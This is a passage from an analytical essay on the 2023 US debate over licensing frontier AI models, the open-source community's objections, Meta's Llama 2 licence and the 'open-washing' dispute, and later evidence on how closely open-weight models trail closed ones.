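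The text also has no exemption for open-source projects, small companies or university researchers, whom Altman had asked the senators to protect. It uses the word "companies", which may have excluded volunteer groups and universities. A later bill could have settled whether they were covered and when a licence was necessary. "Pre-deployment testing" suggests a check before release, but the senators did not specify whether a company needed permission to start training, or whether the body could revoke a licence, as Graham had wanted.

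The clause does not forbid publishing weights, but some of the four programmes would have been harder than others for an open developer. Meta could assess risks, test a model before release and keep records of its data as well as OpenAI could. Incident reporting would have been harder because Meta, without usage logs, would have had to learn of incidents from the press, its users or the victims. Managing risk after release would have been the main problem if the oversight body had expected developers to correct faults in models already in use, as Anderljung and colleagues had wanted.

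The third part called for export controls to limit the transfer of advanced models to China, Russia and other adversaries. A developer that puts weights on a public website transfers them to everyone, including people in those countries, so a strict version of this rule could have stopped open releases whatever the licensing body decided. The fourth part, on transparency, was closer to what open-source groups wanted. It would have required developers to disclose essential facts about their training data and give independent researchers the access they needed to evaluate a model. OpenAI had kept GPT-4's training data secret, as Marcus had complained to the senators in May, so it would have had to change more than a group that published everything.

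### The open-source replies

Clement Delangue of Hugging Face had argued for openness before the House Science Committee on 22 June. He said that open science and open-source AI spread the economic gains among many small companies, and give universities, non-profits and governments the means to check the power of large companies. These arguments concerned who benefits from AI and who can inspect it, and largely did not address the senators' point about correction.

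Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and a joint winner of the Turing Award with Bengio, appeared before the Senate Intelligence Committee on 19 September, twelve days after the framework. In his written statement, *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), he named safety and access as the two defining issues and proposed open sharing as a way to start on both. Like LAION, he argued that outsiders could test open models and that businesses could build on them. He compared open models to the free software that runs the internet. He also argued that open sharing would support American leadership, because the world's AI would rest on models that came from the United States and reflected its values.

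LeCun did not mention licensing in the statement. He praised the voluntary commitments that Meta and other companies had made to the White House, and welcomed work with regulators on transparency requirements, safety measures and standards for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. He also wrote that openness "doesn't mean that every model can or should be open sourced". Meta's public position in the Senate was therefore less absolute than its reputation as the champion of open AI suggests.

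LeCun gave senators more detail in person, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Ossoff, who sat on both committees, asked whether LeCun wanted the law to require open source or merely thought it preferable. LeCun answered that the law should "certainly not" require it, but that open source should not be "regulated out of existence" either. He wanted the basic technology to be open and accepted that companies would sell closed products built on it. His main reason was that he expected an AI assistant, in a decade or two, to stand between every person and the digital world and hold most human knowledge. He argued that no single company could train such a system in all the world's languages and cultures, and he thought it too dangerous for one company to own it.

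Martin Heinrich of New Mexico asked whether a company's own safety team could judge if a model was fit for release. LeCun replied that Meta had offered the first LLaMA only to researchers it had vetted, partly to learn how people would use it. For Llama 2, he said, Meta had filtered the training data, and a separate team had spent thousands of hours trying to make the model misbehave. Hackers at a security conference had also tried, and Meta now paid outsiders who reported faults.

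LeCun did not mention in that answer that the controlled trial of the first LLaMA had lasted a week before the torrent appeared. His account of Llama 2 is more persuasive on testing before release, but reports that arrive afterwards mainly help the next version. He also said that three years of open language models had passed and "the harm has not materialized so far". Marcus had told the other committee in May about a suicide in which an open-source chatbot seemed to have played a part. One uncertain case does not show that open models are more dangerous than closed ones, but LeCun's claim was too sweeping. The models of those three years were also weaker than those that worried supporters of licensing.

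Mark Warner of Virginia, the committee's chairman, told LeCun that talk of democratising access reminded him of the early social media companies, which had promised to work out the guardrails later. He saw an argument for letting more people test a model, since ChatGPT's safeguards had failed quickly under pressure from users. But he asked whether the companies releasing models should be the only ones to weigh the risks against the benefits.

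LeCun had conceded that some models should stay closed, and Altman wanted to leave most open projects alone, so they could have agreed about many models. They differed over who should decide about the most capable ones. Altman wanted a federal agency to decide. The procedures LeCun described left the decision with Meta, and he offered no rule by which anyone else could tell when the company had judged wrongly. LAION's March petition also lacked such a rule.

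Another witness, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University, accepted LeCun's comparison with the internet only in part. He agreed that openness helps to spread basic architecture, such as the protocols that let computers exchange data, but he was less convinced of its value for specific powerful models. He considered OpenAI's interface a reasonable balance, since researchers could experiment with ChatGPT while the company imposed rules on its use and kept out developers in China. Warner had raised a similar worry when he opened the hearing, saying that published weights help foreign governments as much as they help startups and universities.

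But Ding's research gave LeCun some support. Ding had found that China was much worse at spreading new technology through its economy than at inventing it, and he thought the United States would do better to advance faster than to close itself off, even if some technology leaked. Whether open weights fit that advice depends on how quickly American firms put them to use compared with Chinese firms, and nobody at the hearing had figures on this.

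On 8 November, Mark Surman, head of the Mozilla Foundation, argued for openness in a submission to the Senate's closed AI forum on privacy and liability. Senators had still not agreed on what they were trying to fix. At the end of the September hearing, Angus King of Maine had asked the witnesses to send him a list of four things Congress should address, because it could not begin to write a law until it knew what the problem was.

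Blumenthal and Hawley did not introduce their licensing regime as a bill in 2023. In June they had introduced a narrower bill to make clear that AI companies could not rely on Section 230, the law that protects websites from being sued over what their users post. Graham and Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts introduced a bill that included licences, but for the dominant online platforms, not AI models. Open-source groups therefore spent the year arguing against an outline with no definitions or exemptions to amend, and a witness such as LeCun could testify without discussing licences. A year later AGORA still listed the framework as proposed and not enacted.

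## The academic case against licensing, June to November 2023

LeCun avoided licences in his statement to the Senate, but academics had been arguing against them since June. Three critiques by computer scientists and lawyers mainly argued that governments could not enforce a licensing rule and that the rule would strengthen the few companies able to comply with it. The fairest way to test both claims is against the strongest version of the proposal, the July paper by Anderljung and colleagues.

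### Why ordinary regulation might come too late

Anderljung and colleagues started from the premise that it is hard to know what a model can do. As language models grew, they had suddenly gained abilities such as doing modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Users find more abilities after launch, for instance that a model solves problems better when told to reason step by step. A developer could therefore unknowingly release a model with a dangerous ability.

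Safeguards were unreliable too, because users kept finding prompts that got round them. Capabilities also spread quickly. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars but running one cost far less, so many more people could misuse a model than could build it. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had a better model. Outside researchers took two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

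Anderljung and colleagues argued against regulating only the uses of AI, as IBM's Montgomery and others wanted, because an unexpected ability might first reach a criminal or a hostile government. They also considered an agency with the power to investigate and fine developers, but they worried about harms so serious that punishing the developer afterwards would not be enough. A licence would require the developer to produce its evidence first.

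They wanted the way a developer could release a model to depend on test results. A chatbot that could answer school biology questions would need no special restrictions. An assistant that could help develop vaccines, but might also predict which pathogens would escape them, could go on sale with safeguards such as customer identity checks. If a model could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture, the developer should withhold it and consider deleting it. Under this test of marginal risk, a capability would count as dangerous only if it made harm significantly more likely than it already was.

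Anderljung and colleagues thought open release could be an important public good. They compared holding back a frontier model to security researchers keeping a flaw secret until the company has had time to fix it. They also suggested the government could help small developers with the costs of a licence.

The weak point was testing, since they wrote that methods for detecting dangerous capabilities were at an early stage. They had no definite recommendation for deciding in advance which planned models might have such capabilities. They also warned that hasty regulation could burden safety research.

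### Whether a government could enforce a licence

Kapoor and Narayanan published *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* a month before that paper, in response to earlier proposals from OpenAI and others. They pointed out that a malicious developer would not apply for a licence. To catch one, the government would have to monitor the data centres used for training, perhaps by making them report any customer who used more than a set amount of computing. But training a model of any given ability keeps getting cheaper, so the reporting limit would have to keep falling, and officials would have to watch more and more customers in every country with enough chips.

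Kapoor and Narayanan's example was Falcon, then one of the most capable open models. Its developers used 384 Nvidia A100 chips for 60 days, or 552,960 chip-hours. At Amazon's prices of $1.44 to $4.10 per chip-hour, that would have cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated less than $1 million, which requires a price below about $1.81 an hour. They noted that bulk prices are generally lower, so their estimate is plausible for a large customer, but a small group paying the top rate would have spent more than twice as much. Their argument holds even at the higher figure, because many companies could afford $2.3 million.

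A more serious problem is that Falcon was not a frontier model. An A100 peaks at about 312 trillion operations a second, so the whole run could not have exceeded about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the 10^26 that Anderljung and colleagues suggested. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, wrote that the best open models of July 2023 were about as good as the cheaper commercial ones and worse than GPT-4, which he estimated had cost perhaps $100 million to train. Falcon is good evidence that a government could not license everyone who trains a useful model, but neither Altman nor Anderljung and colleagues had proposed that.

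The trend in costs is better evidence. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that training an image classifier to the same standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019, which means the cost halved roughly every 15 months. At that rate, abilities that cost $100 million to produce today would cost $10 million after a little over four years and $1 million after eight and a half. They concluded that requiring a licence for such models could gain "a few years of time" at most. Their figure supports this conclusion if, at $10 million, there would be too many developers to police.

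The computation needed to train a language model of a given ability seems to have fallen faster than that. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. In May 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an updated version of its open-weight model R1, which Epoch estimates took 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP. R1 was also the better model, scoring 142 on Epoch's index of general capability against GPT-4's 126. So the computation needed to match GPT-4 fell at least fivefold in 26 months, halving every 11 months or faster. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train could be matched for $10 million after about three years and $1 million after about six, even if chips became no cheaper. These numbers are rough, because Epoch's figure for GPT-4 is an estimate and the count for R1 may leave out computation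 spent on other models whose outputs helped to train it.

A delay of a few years might still be useful. Drug companies could use it to prepare vaccines, and software companies could use it to repair their systems, as they do when researchers keep a flaw secret. Kapoor and Narayanan treated the delay as a reason to reject licensing, but the delay's value depends on how dangerous the capability is and what governments do in the meantime. Anderljung and colleagues had also suggested a threshold that would fall automatically as developers found more efficient methods. This would keep the same abilities covered for longer, but it would also bring in more developers each year, which Kapoor and Narayanan expected to require draconian surveillance.

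Howard, a founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, thought governments couldn't enforce a limit on computing even at the start. His essay began as a critical review of an advance copy of the Anderljung paper. He argued that the chips used for training are the same kind that people buy for computer games, and that more of them were in gaming machines than in use for AI. Volunteers could connect their machines over the internet to train a model together, much as people had lent home computers to scientific projects such as Folding@home. To prevent this, a government would need every chip maker to build monitoring into its products. Yonadav Shavit, who contributed to the Anderljung paper, had written elsewhere that policing personal computers would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds".

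Howard admitted that such a campaign would be difficult to organise. He made a stronger argument about theft, that anyone who can bribe or blackmail an employee can get a copy of a model's weights. He also calculated that thousands of large companies, and most governments, could afford $100 million to train their own. The development licence would partly address theft, because the developer would have to prove that it could protect its weights. It would do little to limit who trains models, since a company that could afford the training could usually afford to apply for a licence too.

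Howard proposed regulating how AI is used and protecting dangerous equipment instead. If someone could make a pathogen with a DNA printer, he wrote, securing all the printers would be a big job, but much smaller than controlling the world's computers. Anderljung and colleagues also wanted companies that make DNA to order to screen for dangerous sequences, so the disagreement was about whether such measures would be enough without licensing. Howard thought that an AI able to exploit a weakness could also help people find it first, though finding it first may not be enough if the weakness takes years to fix.

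### Whether a licence would address the right problem

In November, eleven lawyers and computer scientists, mostly at Stanford, raised a different problem: AI rules could fail even if every developer obeyed them. They made the argument in a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), and at greater length in a law review article, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024). They examined whether officials could carry out disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and whether each would reduce the harm that had prompted it. They called a rule that would not reduce that harm a "regulatory mismatch".

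Guha and colleagues doubted that a licensing regulator would know what to test. Engineers can design crash tests to imitate common accidents because they know how people use cars. A foundation model has no fixed use, so no list of tests could cover everything that customers might do with it. Developers also change their models often, so the regulator would have to decide which changes were large enough to need a new licence. If small changes needed one, repairs would be delayed, but if only very large changes did, a company could get a weak model approved and then improve it without a new licence.

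The Food and Drug Administration, which Marcus had offered the Senate as a model, had already faced both problems. By August 2024 it had approved 950 medical devices that used AI. It had also begun letting manufacturers describe some future changes in their original application instead of seeking new approval for each one. Guha and colleagues thought this experience would be useful, though most of those devices do only one medical job. The group also worried about the speed of review. In the late 1980s and early 1990s the agency typically took 2.8 years to review a drug. By 2018 a standard application took about ten months, but researchers suspected that the agency was saving time by accepting weaker evidence.

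Biological weapons were their main example of mismatch. They argued that if the dangerous step takes place in a poorly regulated laboratory, a licence for language models won't prevent it, and the government would do better to control the laboratory and its suppliers. The argument works well for a model that repeats what is in a library, but less well for the kind that worried Anderljung and colleagues, which could guide a beginner through the laboratory work.

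Guha and colleagues also argued that small models continued to match large ones, so a licence based on computing power might miss the models that mattered. They cited a company's claim to have equalled the largest version of GPT-2 with far less computation. This was weak evidence, because GPT-2 dates from 2019 and was far behind the models that anyone proposed to license, but better evidence arrived later.

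### Whether licences would entrench the leading companies

Kapoor and Narayanan argued that licensing would worsen the existing concentration in the AI industry by reducing the number of developers that could build the best models. In 2023 a few companies stood to gain most from AI, including Google, Microsoft and Apple through their products, OpenAI and Anthropic by selling access to models, and Nvidia by selling chips. If thousands of applications relied on one model, an attacker who found a flaw in it could exploit them all. If employers used the same hiring software, an applicant rejected by one might be rejected by all. A few companies would also decide what chatbots could discuss, and could dismiss critics for lacking a licence and the expertise that went with it.

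Howard's version was about power as well as markets. He argued that nobody can guarantee the safety of a general-purpose model, any more than that of a computer or a pen. A regulator who demanded a guarantee would have to limit the public to a restricted service such as ChatGPT, without access to the model itself. Employees of the licensed companies would still have the full model and could adapt it, study its internals and use it to build a better one, so their advantage would grow. He expected ruthless people to seek control of those companies, or of the board that issued the licences.

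This overstates what the proposal required. Anderljung and colleagues asked for a risk assessment, and would have let developers release many models without special restrictions. Howard wrote that if progress in AI levelled off, licensing would at worst be unnecessary and lead to some regulatory capture, which "would be a shame, but we can live with it". He predicted disaster only if AI became the most powerful technology in history, but that is also when an open release would be most dangerous. He was relying on most people being well-intentioned and on defenders gaining more from the technology than attackers, and he gave no measurements of either.

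Guha and colleagues supported the economic argument with evidence from other licensed industries. One study of 63 new medicines approved between 2009 and 2018 put the median cost of bringing one to market at $1.1 billion. Another found that makers of new high-risk medical devices faced meaningful competition only from established firms. Research on occupational licences was mixed. Licences had improved the quality of some previously unregulated health services, but stricter requirements brought smaller and smaller gains. States where doctors' groups lobbied more were more likely to have such licences.

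The drug figure covers all research and development, so it overstates the burden of the licence. Developers of frontier models also face high costs without one. Compliance costs of $2 million would add 2 per cent to the cost of a $100 million training run, but would roughly triple the cost of a Falcon-sized project at $1 million. How far licensing would protect the leaders therefore depends heavily on the threshold, because at 10^26 FLOP the cheaper project would need no licence.

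Anderljung and colleagues had accepted that licensing could centralise power. They suggested subsidising small developers, letting officials stop licensed companies from abusing their position, and ensuring wide access to low-risk systems. These measures might lower prices for customers, but would not have let a university publish a powerful model without permission.

### Whether the two claims contradict each other

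Critics claimed both that licensing could not be enforced and that it would protect OpenAI from rivals. Supporters had an obvious objection, which was that a licence keeps rivals out only if the government can stop them from training powerful models without one.

The best reply is that a licence mainly restrains people who obey the law. A university, a startup or a platform such as Hugging Face could not openly publish an unlicensed model, because the government would know whom to sue. A criminal gang could still steal a model, and a foreign government could train its own. Howard expected organised crime and governments, as well as big companies, to keep full access, so he thought licensing would exclude harmless people without stopping dangerous ones. Even if licensing worked for only a few years, the licensed companies could use that time to win customers and collect data, and would keep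 their lead after enforcement broke down.

This reply makes the claims consistent but weakens the first. Most people who might misuse a model can't train or steal one, so they depend on a developer publishing its weights legally, as Meta did with Llama 2 in July 2023. Licensing that stopped legal publication would keep powerful models from most of them, even if it failed against spies and rich gangs. Anderljung and colleagues most feared a non-expert trying to make a biological weapon, who would probably need someone else to publish the model.

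What the critics needed was a developer that could publish a powerful model legally from a country that did not require a licence.

### What happened without licences

Several Chinese companies have since done so. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Chinese developers have become particularly important providers of open-weight models. The leading ones include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. An American licensing requirement would not have stopped them from training or publishing a model, and an American criminal could have downloaded it as easily as anyone else.

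They have also stayed close to the leading closed models. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that since January the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap on its index was 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* estimates a lag of about three months for October 2025 and lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match the frontier within a year.

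*How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, gives a longer estimate. For each of 17 benchmarks, it counted the months between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open model matching it. The gap was four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten on tests with private ones. One likely reason is that developers, deliberately or not, train their models on the public questions, which would make the private tests a better guide. But to keep private questions secret, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, and faults in those companies' software could make the models look worse than they are.

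The estimates also differ on whether the gap is growing or shrinking. *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that it had narrowed since January 2025, while the LessWrong analysis found that it was smallest that month and had grown since. None of the estimates puts open models more than a year behind. They all measure how quickly open developers caught up without needing a licence, so they cannot show how much licensing would have slowed those developers.

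This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's doubts about enforcement, though not quite for the reason they gave. They expected falling costs to produce too many developers to police, but the leading open models still come from a fairly small number of companies, not from Howard's volunteers with gaming machines. Governments could in principle regulate these companies if China and the United States acted together. An American licence alone would not have contained them, and Kapoor and Narayanan had said that enforcement would need international cooperation on an unprecedented scale.

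By Epoch's estimates, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have required a licence for Grok 4 but not for Kimi K2.5, even if both had been American. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, in January 2026, after training it with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about a seventeenth of the threshold. Elon Musk's company xAI had released Grok 4, a closed model, six months earlier, and Epoch's speculative estimate of its training compute is 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 and Grok 4 scored 147, a difference well within the margin of error. A threshold that started at 10^26 FLOP in July 2023 and halved every 11 months would still have been about 1.5 × 10^25 in January 2026, more than twice what Kimi K2.5 used.

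A threshold that high would have done little of the harm that critics feared, because it would have exempted the open models competing with OpenAI and Google. It would also have done little good, since people could have downloaded models with comparable abilities from an unlicensed developer. A much lower threshold would have brought more models under the licence and excluded more competitors. Blumenthal and Hawley's framework gave no figure, so its critics could reasonably assume that the threshold would be low.

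Models have competed vigorously without licences. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that since 2023 the number of open-weight models, and of organisations making them, has grown faster than the number of closed ones. In one marketplace the open models' share varied with their price and ability relative to closed models, which suggests that customers treat the two as substitutes. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites one developer's estimate that an hour of programming help cost about $10 on a leading American model and less than 50 cents on DeepSeek's.

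That study also reports that American firms were moving work to Chinese models to save money. A licensing requirement that discouraged such releases would have cost these customers money, although nobody can say how much, and an American rule might not have discouraged the Chinese releases at all. The study found that competition mainly pushed down the price of models. It did less damage to the other things large companies sell, which are distribution, their own data and an established relationship with the customer. Google, Microsoft and Apple had those advantages in 2023, when Kapoor and Narayanan named them among the likely winners, and could keep them without licensing.

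## Llama 2, its licence and the charge of open-washing, July to October 2023

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, six weeks after Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg about the LLaMA leak. Meta had chosen which applicants received the first LLaMA, but anyone who gave the company contact details and accepted its licence could download Llama 2's weights, and most businesses could build products on them. Meta called the model open source, and people who had spent decades defining the term quickly rejected the label. The dispute mattered for regulation because anyone who wanted to exempt open-source AI from a rule would have to define it.

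### What Meta published and what it kept back

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, each in a base and a chat version. The base version continues text, as the first LLaMA did. To make the chat version, Meta first trained the model on example answers. People then compared alternative answers to the same request, and Meta trained a separate model to predict their choices and adjusted the chat model to produce answers that this second model rated highly. Meta also trained a 34-billion-parameter version but delayed its release because it had not had time to test it for dangerous behaviour.

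The largest base model scored 68.9 per cent on the MMLU exam, close to GPT-3.5's 70.0 and far below GPT-4's 86.4. GPT-3.5 was the OpenAI model behind the original ChatGPT. The Llama model was much weaker at writing code.

More than 350 people had tried to get harmful answers from the chat models. After several rounds of testing and retraining, the average tester went from finding 1.8 prompts per hour that drew a harmful answer from the smallest model to finding 0.45. The team also tested whether the models would help with nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and called the findings marginal. All this work went into the chat version, but Meta also published the base version, so a user who wanted a model without safety training could choose that one. On a test that prompts a model towards hateful text, the 70-billion-parameter base model produced toxic output 24.6 per cent of the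 time and the chat model 0.01 per cent.

Meta gave much less detail about Llama 2's training data than it had about the first LLaMA's in February. The first LLaMA paper listed each source and its share of the text. For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues reported two trillion tokens from "publicly available sources", none of them from Meta's own products, but did not name the sources. Earlier in July the comedian Sarah Silverman and two other authors had sued Meta for copyright infringement, so the company had a reason to say less. Meta also did not release the more than one million examples that people had written or rated for the chat version.

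Without the training data, outsiders could not repeat some of Meta's own checks. Meta had searched the data for questions from standard tests, since a model that has seen the questions gets an inflated score. On MMLU questions with little or no overlap with the data, the largest model scored 68.0, slightly below its 68.9 on the full test.

Meta (2023) released the model with a three-sentence *Statement of Support for Meta's Open Approach to Today's AI*, which had about a hundred signatures. The signatories backed "an open innovation approach to AI" that would bring "visibility, scrutiny and trust". They included professors from Harvard, Berkeley, Pretoria and Kinshasa, a minister from the United Arab Emirates, the technology chief of Hugging Face and a manager from IBM. Many had money at stake. Seven came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Others worked for Nvidia, AMD, Intel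 and Qualcomm, which make the chips that run such models, or headed Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell labelled training data.

The statement does not contain the phrase "open source" or mention licensing or any other regulation. It refers only to "today's Llama models", so signatories did not commit themselves to the release of stronger ones. Nobody signed on behalf of EleutherAI, LAION or Mozilla, although Meta may not have asked them. OpenUK (2023), a non-profit that represents Britain's open-technology sector, joined the statement and described the release as "open innovation" under a "community licence", which was more accurate than Meta's own label.

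### The licence

Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* lets people use, modify and redistribute the model for free, but a few of its terms drew most of the objections.

Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission to use Llama 2, and Meta could grant or refuse it "in its sole discretion". Fortune (2023) noted that this seemed to shut out some of Meta's social media competitors, such as Snapchat, which had reached 750 million. The count applied only to the month before Llama 2's release, so a startup that passed 700 million users in 2025 would not have needed permission. The few very large companies that did need it could have afforded to train their own models.

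Another clause barred all users from using Llama 2 or its outputs "to improve any other large language model", except one derived from Llama 2. A university group that trained one of EleutherAI's models on 50,000 sample answers from the chat model would have broken the licence. The Stanford group had made Alpaca this way with an OpenAI model, and OpenAI's terms contained a similar ban. Meta's ban was broader in one respect, because it applied whether or not the new model competed with Meta's. The clause therefore pushed people who built on Llama 2 to stay with it. AI News reported that Meta later joined Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM and others in a letter defending the practice of training one model on another's outputs.

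The licence also required users to follow an acceptable use policy. This prohibited crime, fraud, spam and harassment, as well as activities that risked death or injury, including military uses and uses related to guns, controlled substances and "critical infrastructure". A water company that wanted the model to summarise its maintenance manuals could not easily tell whether the policy allowed it. If Meta found that a user had broken the terms, it could end the licence and require the user to delete the model.

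### Why the Open Source Initiative objected

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit founded in 1998, maintains the Open Source Definition and decides which software licences satisfy it. In *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, the OSI welcomed the release but asked Meta to correct its description of Llama 2 as open source. The definition forbids licences to discriminate against persons or groups, as the 700-million-user clause did, or against fields of endeavour, as the acceptable use policy did. The OSI did not mention the ban on training other models, though that also restricts how people may use the software.

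The OSI defended the rule against restricting uses, even harmful ones, by arguing that nobody can know in advance what a technology will be good for. Linux runs medical devices and rockets because its developers did not list permitted purposes. The OSI thought that Meta's policy could block valuable work on controlled drugs or infrastructure. It even worried about requiring users to obey the law, because laws conflict between countries and some are unjust.

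Senators had criticised Meta in June for releasing a powerful tool with too few protections, and the OSI now criticised the few legal protections Meta had added. The policy did little to address the senators' concern, because swindlers would ignore it, but it could deter careful companies with lawyers. It mostly burdened people who would have behaved well anyway.

The Register's *Metas Llama 2 is not open source* (2023) was less polite than the OSI, accusing Meta of "open source washing an open but ultimately proprietary" model. In a post reproduced in The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMa 2 is not open source, says open source watchdog*, EleutherAI praised Meta's most permissive licence yet but said it was "extremely sad" about the continuing misinformation. The two organisations disagreed on this even though both were resisting the same kinds of regulation.

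The complaint had little effect on Meta. The company counted more than 150,000 download requests in the first week and wrote that it believed in "open sourcing technology". In a submission to a US government agency the following March, Meta (2024) still asked for support for "responsible open source AI" but called Llama 2 an "open foundation model".

### "Open (For Business)"

Meta could have met the OSI's complaint about labelling by rewriting the licence, but that would not have answered a criticism three researchers made in August. *Open (For Business)* (Widder, Whittaker and West, 2023) argued that even a completely open model leaves power with the companies that control everything else needed to build and use AI. David Gray Widder was at Carnegie Mellon University, Meredith Whittaker headed the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, and Sarah Myers West worked at the AI Now Institute,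 which studies the power of technology companies. They wrote the paper because the loudest calls to exempt open source from regulation were coming from the companies that open models were supposed to threaten.

Widder and colleagues went through the ingredients one at a time, beginning with chips. Meta used 3.3 million chip-hours to train Llama 2, which would have cost about $5 million to $14 million at the Amazon prices Kapoor and Narayanan used for Falcon. A free download saves others that expense, as Meta's team pointed out. But a company that serves a model to millions of people needs chips for every answer, and running the model can cost more than training it. Most developers rent the chips from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. CUDA, the software that gets the best performance from Nvidia's chips, works only on those chips.

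Data is easier to share, and EleutherAI had published an 800-gigabyte collection called the Pile. Developers still have to filter, mix and label raw text, which takes skilled staff and large numbers of poorly paid workers. OpenAI had hired people in Kenya to read and classify disturbing material. Companies rarely publish anything about this work, and Widder and colleagues noted that hardly anyone criticises this as a lack of openness.

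They also argued that a company can profit by giving software away. In their account, IBM put $1 billion into Linux in 1999 to weaken Microsoft, and Google released the Android phone system openly and came to share control of the mobile market with Apple. Meta did something similar with PyTorch, the free toolkit that most AI researchers use. Zuckerberg told investors that because outsiders built with the same tools as Meta, it could more easily fit their work into its products. Llama applied the same approach to AI models. Start-ups that fine-tuned a Llama model were, in the paper's phrase, "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech", because Meta had already made the important decisions about what went into it.

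These arguments bore directly on the campaign against licensing. LAION had told the European Parliament that open models are safer because outsiders can audit them. Widder and colleagues generally agreed, but argued that being allowed to inspect something does not ensure that anyone will. They cited Heartbleed, a flaw that exposed passwords and other private data. It went unnoticed in OpenSSL, a free program that protected about two-thirds of websites and received $2,000 a year in donations. They added that the EU's draft law would have made developers produce much of what an auditor would need, such as documentation and risk assessments. An exemption might therefore reduce the scrutiny that openness was meant to allow.

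They accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's worry that dependence on a few models is dangerous, but thought the industry was already that concentrated without any licensing requirement, and that relying on a handful of open models would be as dangerous as relying on closed ones. They also cited the computer scientist Zeerak Talat's point that exempting the developer of a large model could shift the legal duties onto the small firm that fine-tunes it.

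The paper is weakest on motive. Google and GitHub had selfish reasons to ask the EU for lenient treatment, but so did OpenAI in asking for licences. Widder and colleagues recognised this, noting that OpenAI wanted to spare models at the current level, such as its own GPT-4, and regulate anything significantly more capable. Microsoft, with its ties to both GitHub and OpenAI, stood to gain either way. Pointing out that concentration already existed is also a weak answer to Kapoor and Narayanan, who had claimed that licences would make it worse.

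The argument about resources has held up better, although the later rise of DeepSeek and Moonshot showed that control of the market was less fixed than the paper by Widder and colleagues suggested. Both are still well-funded firms rather than members of the public. Nature published a revised version of the paper in 2024.

Supporters of openness took the criticism seriously. Open Future's *Open Source, AI and the Paradox of Open* (2023) discussed it in September, and its *AI and the Commons* (2024) agreed that openness alone was no "magic bullet" and called for investment in public digital infrastructure. LAION had reached a similar conclusion before Widder and colleagues' paper appeared, when it petitioned for a public laboratory with 100,000 chips. Someone could accept the criticism, oppose licensing and still want governments to pay for computing. Widder and colleagues did not defend licensing.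 They took no position on whether openness was good or bad, and thought the most open projects, such as EleutherAI's, made real auditing possible.

### Scoring the parts separately

Meta's critics often compared Llama 2 with a model that published almost everything. It would be fairer to assess each component, since a developer can publish weights and hide data, or the reverse. Just before Llama 2 came out, *Opening up ChatGPT* (Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse, 2023), a paper by three linguists at Radboud University in the Netherlands, did this for 15 open alternatives to ChatGPT. It marked each project as open, partly open or closed on 13 features, including the code, the training data, the weights, the human feedback data, the licence and the scientific documentation.

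Two projects ranked highest. One was built on BLOOMZ, a version of the BLOOM model trained to follow instructions, and the other was LAION's Open Assistant, for which volunteers had written the feedback data. Many others called themselves open source but were built on a large company's model and inherited data that nobody outside the company had seen. At most half shared their feedback data, and none had a peer-reviewed paper. Liesenfeld and colleagues also found that the developer of the Falcon models offered them for commercial use, although they incorporated data whose creators had prohibited such use.

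Llama 2 was released too late to be included in this survey. On the same criteria, it would have earned full marks for its weights, none for its training or feedback data, and at best a partial mark for its licence.

Llama 2 did much better in October, when *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) ranked it first. The researchers, mostly at Stanford, drew up 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the developer discloses the size of the model, and answered them from public information for ten developers. Meta scored 54, against an average of 37. Hugging Face, scored for BLOOMZ, came second, and Amazon came last with 12. The table shows the percentage of available points scored in some of the index's areas.

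| Area | Llama 2 | BLOOMZ | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Human labour | 29 | 86 | 14 |
| Computation | 57 | 14 | 14 |
| Access to the model | 100 | 100 | 67 |
| Risks | 57 | 0 | 57 |
| Measures against risks | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Usage policy | 40 | 20 | 80 |

Meta ranked first in large part because its long paper covered risks and safety work, which the volunteers behind BLOOMZ had written little about. BLOOMZ scored clearly higher on data and labour, the parts that Widder and colleagues cared about. The ranking doesn't contradict the OSI's verdict, because the index measured what developers disclosed, not what users were free to do. A company could earn points for publishing a list of prohibited uses, even though those prohibitions would keep the OSI from calling its model open source.

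The index still gave the open side useful evidence. On questions about how they had built their models, the three developers that released weights averaged 53 per cent and the seven others 9 per cent. On questions about what happens after release, the averages were much closer, at 49 and 43 per cent, although a company that runs its own service can much more easily find out who uses it. Three open developers are a small sample. No developer, open or closed, scored a point for disclosing the copyright status of its data.

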